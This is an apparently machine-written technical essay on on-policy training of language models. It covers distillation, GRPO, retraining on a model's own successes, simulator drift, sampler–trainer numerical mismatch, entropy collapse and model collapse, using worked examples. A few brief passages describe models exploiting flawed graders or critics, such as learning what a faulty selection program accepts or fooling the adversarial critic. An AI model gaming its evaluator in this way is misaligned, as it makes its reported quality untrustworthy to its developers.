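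As *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, this direction of the divergence strongly penalises text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but puts little direct pressure on the student to learn good continuations it never samples. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem by two methods equally often and the student always uses one of them. The divergence is then only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the teacher never scores the other method because it never appears in the student's samples.

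Developers use on-policy distillation largely because it takes little compute. A teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is usually one number for a whole attempt. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the Qwen3 team reported better results than reinforcement learning for about a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports replicating Qwen3's results on reasoning tests, also with a fraction of the compute. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, puts the score at 70% on the 2024 AIME. These figures don't measure drift. A student could score higher because it makes fewer first mistakes, without recovering any better from the ones it makes.

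A version that needs less compute has the student sample just one token after a real prefix, then has the teacher score the next position. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this to train small models that answer questions about images. The full method scored a relative 2.6% higher than ordinary distillation, but it also changed how the students learned to process images, so it is unclear how much the sampled token contributed. This version teaches a student to handle one mistake, but not several in a row.

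In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as the solution to the problem. *CV-OPD* (2026) cites findings that this can leak answers to the student and encourage it to rationalise an answer instead of deriving it. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, and found that self-distillation made reasoning models worse on long reasoning traces. One possible reason is that a teacher that already has the solution needs less searching and double-checking, so its scores discourage the student from doing either.

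### Retraining on successful attempts

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, only a score. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and gives each output an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, so when a right answer contains a slip and then a correction, training reinforces both. This can teach the model to recover, but only if some of the samples recover. Reinforcing the slip along with the correction may also explain why ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed Qwen3-8B's recovery rate in Li and Cai's tests.

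In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues analyse a simpler form of this training. A model learns from records of other agents, and to make it act well, one asks it to continue records that end in a reward. They then retrain the model on its own successful attempts. They show that this corrects a fault they call predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its current action as if a less competent agent would choose the later ones. (Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence is unrelated.)

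One example is a card game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. So a third of the winners started with a diamond, and a model that imitates winners starts with a diamond a third of the time.

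This is a mistake, because the model would play the rest of the game perfectly. Every winning record that starts with a diamond continues with two more, so the model would always pick them too. The table, calculated from the rules, shows what happens when the model repeatedly retrains on its own wins.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model imitating the winners | 33% | 67% |
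| After retraining once | 50% | 75% |
| After retraining twice | 67% | 83% |
| After retraining three times | 80% | 90% |

The odds of starting with a diamond double each time. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any finite task of this kind, such retraining converges to an optimal policy if the initial policy gives every action some probability in every state. A model that starts with no chance of playing a diamond would never learn to play one. The proof also assumes that the model learns each new distribution exactly. The final policy is optimal only for the reward used to select the attempts, so if a faulty program selects them, the model learns to produce attempts that the program accepts.

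They treat auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model takes its own guess as evidence, as a separate problem, and solve it by training on what really happened after the model's own actions, including failures. In their test, a model had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches, ten with the same correct setting in every game and five with settings that were random in each game. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so after flipping a switch it expected the lock to open, even though it was guessing.

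After the model trained on its own games, the divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true chance fell from 1.39 to 0.18. It opened the lock only slightly more often, in 17.1% of games instead of 16.3%, so the training mainly made its predictions more realistic. This training also depends on the lock giving a true result. A model that writes a doubtful date gets no such result, so it learns nothing from the date unless somebody checks it.

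In a second experiment, a network with 2.7 million parameters was trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then retrained twice on 10,000 of its own games. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The measure of incoherence fell and then rose, which is compatible with the theorem because it guarantees improvement only in the limit. Nobody has shown that these results hold for full-sized language models.

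### Drift in a market simulator

Direct measurements of drift before and after on-policy training are rare. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Its 78.5-million-parameter model generates the stream of orders and cancellations for Google's shares, using 26 tokens per message. Like a language model, it learns by teacher forcing and then continues from its own output.

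The model generated 500 messages from each of 4,096 starting points in real market data. At each position, the distribution of its tokens was compared with that of the real continuations, using KL divergence adjusted for how predictable the position was. The divergence grew 3.1-fold from the first 25 messages to the last 25.

They then trained a second network, the critic, to distinguish real message streams from generated ones. At each step they made 16 slightly altered copies of the model, had the critic score their output, and moved the model's weights towards the copies it rated most realistic. A KL penalty kept the model near the original. After this training, the divergence grew only 2.3-fold, and the excess that built up over the run was 26% smaller (95% interval 20% to 33%). An equal amount of extra teacher forcing had no clear effect on the drift, which is good evidence that training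 on free runs caused the reduction.

However, the improvement at the end of the run is smaller than 26%. In the table, the original model's divergence over the first 25 messages is set to 1, and the other values are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | First 25 messages | Last 25 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Trained with altered copies | about 1.2 | about 2.75 |
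| Trained with GRPO | 1.75 | about 3.07 |

Both trained versions drift more slowly but start further from real data. With GRPO, the two effects almost cancel out, so slower drift alone is a poor measure of success. The drift measure also compares one token position at a time, so it can miss errors in how tokens fit together. On a broader set of market statistics, error fell by about 17%, but the gap between buying and selling prices became 34% less realistic. The critic's input never included the full list of outstanding orders, which determines that gap.

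In three longer trial runs, realism improved for 15 to 20 steps, then declined as the model began to exploit the critic's weaknesses. By step 50, one model was 25% less realistic than before training, and the other two were about as realistic as when they started. Bismuth and colleagues therefore used statistics that didn't come from the critic to choose which version to keep. This requires an independent measure of quality, which is harder to find for ordinary writing.

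### Prefixes that training never reaches

On-policy training corrects a model only on text that it samples. Suppose a training run samples 10,000 outputs for each of 1,000 updates, or 10 million in all. A prefix with a probability of one in a million will turn up about ten times, and if one in ten continuations from it is harmful, the run will include about one harmful example. A prefix with a probability of one in 100 million has about a 90% chance of never appearing in the run, even though a user might type it.

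*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for programs that help robots plan. A world model predicts what would follow from each possible plan, and a planner carries out the plan with the best predicted result. The model can have zero error on its training data and arbitrarily large error elsewhere. Because the planner searches through many plans, it tends to find situations where the model predicts a better result than the robot would get.

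A theorem in You et al. states that training a world model on its own multi-step predictions reduces errors only in situations the training covers. Errors elsewhere remain, so the planner succeeds no more often than before. This conclusion seems too strong, because a network uses the same weights everywhere, and training therefore also changes its predictions in situations the training doesn't cover, for better or worse. In the paper's own experiments, planners succeeded 91.3% of the time at a pushing task after multi-step training, compared with 84.7% after ordinary training. However, You et al. ran only three models of each kind and attribute part of the difference to one weak run. A better reading of the theorem is that the training loss gives no guarantee about situations the training doesn't cover.

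The set of visited prefixes also changes during training. As a model improves, it stops making some mistakes, so new samples no longer include practice at recovering from them. DAgger preserves this practice by keeping all its earlier data. Qiu and colleagues replaced the retriever's own queries in each round, but kept correct queries as half of the training data. They wanted the retriever to keep practising on long correct histories, which it seldom reached by itself on difficult questions.

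### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even the visited prefixes may not come from exactly the model being trained. Developers usually sample outputs with fast software built for running models, then compute the updates with separate training software. The two programs use the same weights but do the arithmetic in a different order, so rounding can give them slightly different probabilities for the same token.

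BF16, a common number format for training, keeps eight significant binary digits. If a program adds 1 to 256 in BF16, the result rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Such rounding differences slightly change the probability of each token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they cause more trouble in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of the network for each token, because a tiny change can select different parts.

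Over a long output, the differences can build up. Suppose the two programs' log probabilities differ by 0.001 nats at each of 10,000 tokens. If the signs of the differences are random, the probability of the whole output typically changes by about 10%. If the differences all have the same sign, it changes by a factor of about 22,000.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that this mismatch was by itself a significant trigger of training collapse. The paper compared runs that had the mismatch with runs that avoided it by using sampling software built to match the trainer's probabilities exactly.

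A common remedy multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability for that token to the sampler's. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes versions that cap extreme ratios or discard unreliable tokens. But each ratio corrects only for the difference at its own token, not for the probability of the prefix, which also came from the sampler.

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to rounding in BF16 and reports that switching to FP16, which keeps eleven binary digits, almost eliminates it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes during training and proposes repeatedly halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The two findings are compatible, since rounding can start a mismatch that large updates then make worse.

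### Losing variety

Reinforcement learning can also cause entropy collapse, in which a model's entropy falls very low during training. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem by three methods, which it uses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The most common method works 90% of the time and the other two each work 80% of the time. If the model retrains on its successes, as in the card game, each round multiplies a method's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After 20 rounds, the most common method has a 91% share. Entropy has fallen from 1.03 nats to 0.35, but success has risen only from 85% to 89%.

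*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more likely. It also finds that models with more severe collapse are less well calibrated, so their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right. Low entropy may prevent some slips, but it also narrows the range of prefixes the model trains on.

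Simple countermeasures have limited effect. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites findings that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse without preventing it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding a fixed entropy term to the objective isn't enough either. A KL penalty can help preserve entropy, but it limits how much the model can learn. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* proposes adjusting the weight of the positive-advantage tokens during training.

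Model collapse is a different problem that arises when each new model trains on unfiltered text from the previous one. No reward, teacher or expert adds information, so each model learns from the previous one's chance errors. Suppose a program estimates the chance of heads, p, from 100 real coin tosses, then uses that estimate to generate 100 tosses of its own. A second program learns only from those tosses, a third learns only from the second's, and so on. On average, variety, measured by p(1 − p), shrinks by 1% per generation and by 63% over 100 generations. Eventually the programs generate only heads or only tails.

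Keeping the real data prevents this. If each program instead learns from the 100 real tosses and everything earlier programs wrote, each new batch is a smaller share of the total and so has less influence. The expected loss of variety then stays within 0.65%, however many generations follow.
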